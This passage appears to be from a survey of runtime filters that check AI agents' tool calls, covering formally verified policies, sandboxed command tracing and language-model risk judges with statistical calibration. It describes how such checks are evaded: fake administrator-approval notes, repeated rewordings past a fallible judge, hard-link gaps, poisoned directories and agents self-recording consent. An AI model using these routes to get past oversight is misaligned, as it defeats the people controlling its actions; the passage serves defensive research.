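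An agent could also satisfy the rule without the customer's consent. In these tests, the agent recorded approval by calling a special tool, which it could do without asking the customer. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the database while the agent is working, which is unrealistic for a shop with several employees.

### Tether checks what a command really does

LeanGuard and Agent-C evaluate a call using its name, its arguments and facts they can look up. This information is not enough to determine the effects of a call such as "run this script", since the script can read any file and contact any server. On DTap, LeanGuard blocked 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects, and almost half were general shell commands.

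*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by running each command in a sandbox first. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system, keeps its file changes in a temporary layer and holds back its network traffic. It then translates the observed behavior into actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise, it discards both.

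Files carry labels such as "public" and "sensitive", and the labels follow the data. Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical. Tether still blocks the upload if the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label.

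Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven invariants of their policy for traces of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory if none is there at the start. They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 4.7 percent of harmless runs. The language-model monitor built into the coding tool Claude Code caught 91.6 percent of the attacks with its default settings and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs.

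The policy may not repeat its perfect score on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined it on runs from the benchmarks. They also counted only runs in which Tether could follow every action. Between 22 and 28 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, required someone to understand the content, for example to notice malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. Many others used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not follow.

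The translation from operating-system requests to actions has not been proved correct. Sistla and colleagues tested it by moving data between files in many ways and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also told a language model to try to get past the filter. Against an early version, it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. One gap was that Tether did not track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, the success rate was zero on a test set of only ten tasks. The gaps were in how Tether observes commands, which the Lean proofs assume is correct.

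Tether sometimes has to count secret files as read even if the agent never uses their contents. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens secret files, and Tether then blocks the agent's later actions.

### Wrong evidence and missing rules

When a customer writes "yes, but not more than 50 euros", a program must turn this into a record the filter can check. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model did this and left the payment limit out of at least one record, so the filter correctly enforced a consent the customer had not given.

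A filter can follow its rules exactly and still allow the wrong action if a source it relies on is wrong. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a Lean-checked system for permissions that an agent can use up. In its main example, an agent may send a summary of a private report to Alice once, at the address listed in a company directory. If an attacker changes the directory, the filter lets the summary go to the wrong person.

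The same example shows how easily a policy can omit a necessary rule. A natural policy lets the agent send only public information to Alice. This protects the private report, but the agent can still use up its only permitted message by sending Alice unrelated public text. To prevent this, the policy must require that the text comes from the program that summarises reports. It must also require that the program's input is the private report, because otherwise the agent can give it something else.

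Changes to a policy can create new errors, even if they only extend permissions. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, with the permission for B listed first, and the filter uses the first permission that fits. An engineer extends the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission. It can no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which the original policy did not allow.

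Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues can often prove that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test with 51 policy changes, their checks approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that did not. The checks do not test whether the new policy is safe. For example, allowing two messages to Alice instead of one preserves every existing task, but it lets the agent break the rule that it may send the report only once.

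### Predicates that need a judge

Some rules depend on a question that no simple program can answer, such as whether an email contains personal data. The usual solution is to have a language model give each proposed action a risk score and to block the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations, which gives the following trade-off.

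| Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, given the available information. The best rule blocks an action when a violation would be sufficiently more likely than a harmless action to produce the observed evidence. No combination of judges or prompts can do better with the same information, so a filter that already uses this rule can improve only with more information.

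It is useful to know who asked for the action. Ray built 123 pairs with the same action and instruction, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted source in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the version from the untrusted source a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

Conformal prediction can use a judge's scores to guarantee that the filter misses a new violation with probability at most τ, a limit the engineer chooses. The engineer collects n known violations and sets the threshold to the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. The filter misses a violation if its score falls below the threshold. If a new violation is like the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs, so the chance that the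 filter misses it is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ.

If k is zero, the filter has to block everything. For τ = 5 percent, this happens with fewer than 19 examples. An agent may also attempt several violations in one run. To keep the chance of missing any of up to 20 violations below 5 percent, the engineer can simply divide the 5 percent by 20, which requires at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division but requires runs that resemble future ones.

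Ray applied the method to 23 judges and 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and half of those had to be kept for testing. At a target of 5 percent, every judge had to block every instruction. At 10 percent, one of the better judges missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions.

The guarantee also depends on new violations resembling the old ones, which an attacker can prevent. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had approved it. With a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η at each of H steps, the limit on the risk of the whole run rises by up to Hη. With η = 0.2 and five steps, that increase can reach 1, which makes the limit useless.

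### How blocking changes what the agent does next

After a denial, an agent may give up, ask the user or try again. In LeanGuard's tests, agents repeated the same call after 30 percent of denials when they were told only that it had not been executed, and after 22 percent when they also received the failed rule and a hint. With the extra information, the share of denied actions that they later carried out correctly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent.

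An agent that keeps retrying wastes time but does not weaken a filter with exact rules, because the filter's proof covers every sequence of proposals. If the filter relies on a fallible judge, each new wording gives the agent another chance to get a violation through. If the judge misses 5 percent of violations, independently each time, an agent that tries 20 versions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

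For this reason, recordings of an agent without a filter cannot show how well a filter will work. Ray gives the example of two agents that behave identically until they are blocked. One then stops, while the other may attempt a new violation. Their recordings without a filter are the same, but the second agent needs a much stricter filter.

Ray therefore reran an agent on AgentDojo with two different judges deciding on each call as it happened. Each row of the table covers 949 runs.

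| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. The larger judge interfered much less, but its reduction in attacks was too small to rule out chance.

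A comparison of 389 matching runs showed that blocking can also lead to attacks. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the filter's net benefit fell from 29 attacks to 7. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but counting only the attacks each judge prevented would have made the larger judge look far more effective than it was.
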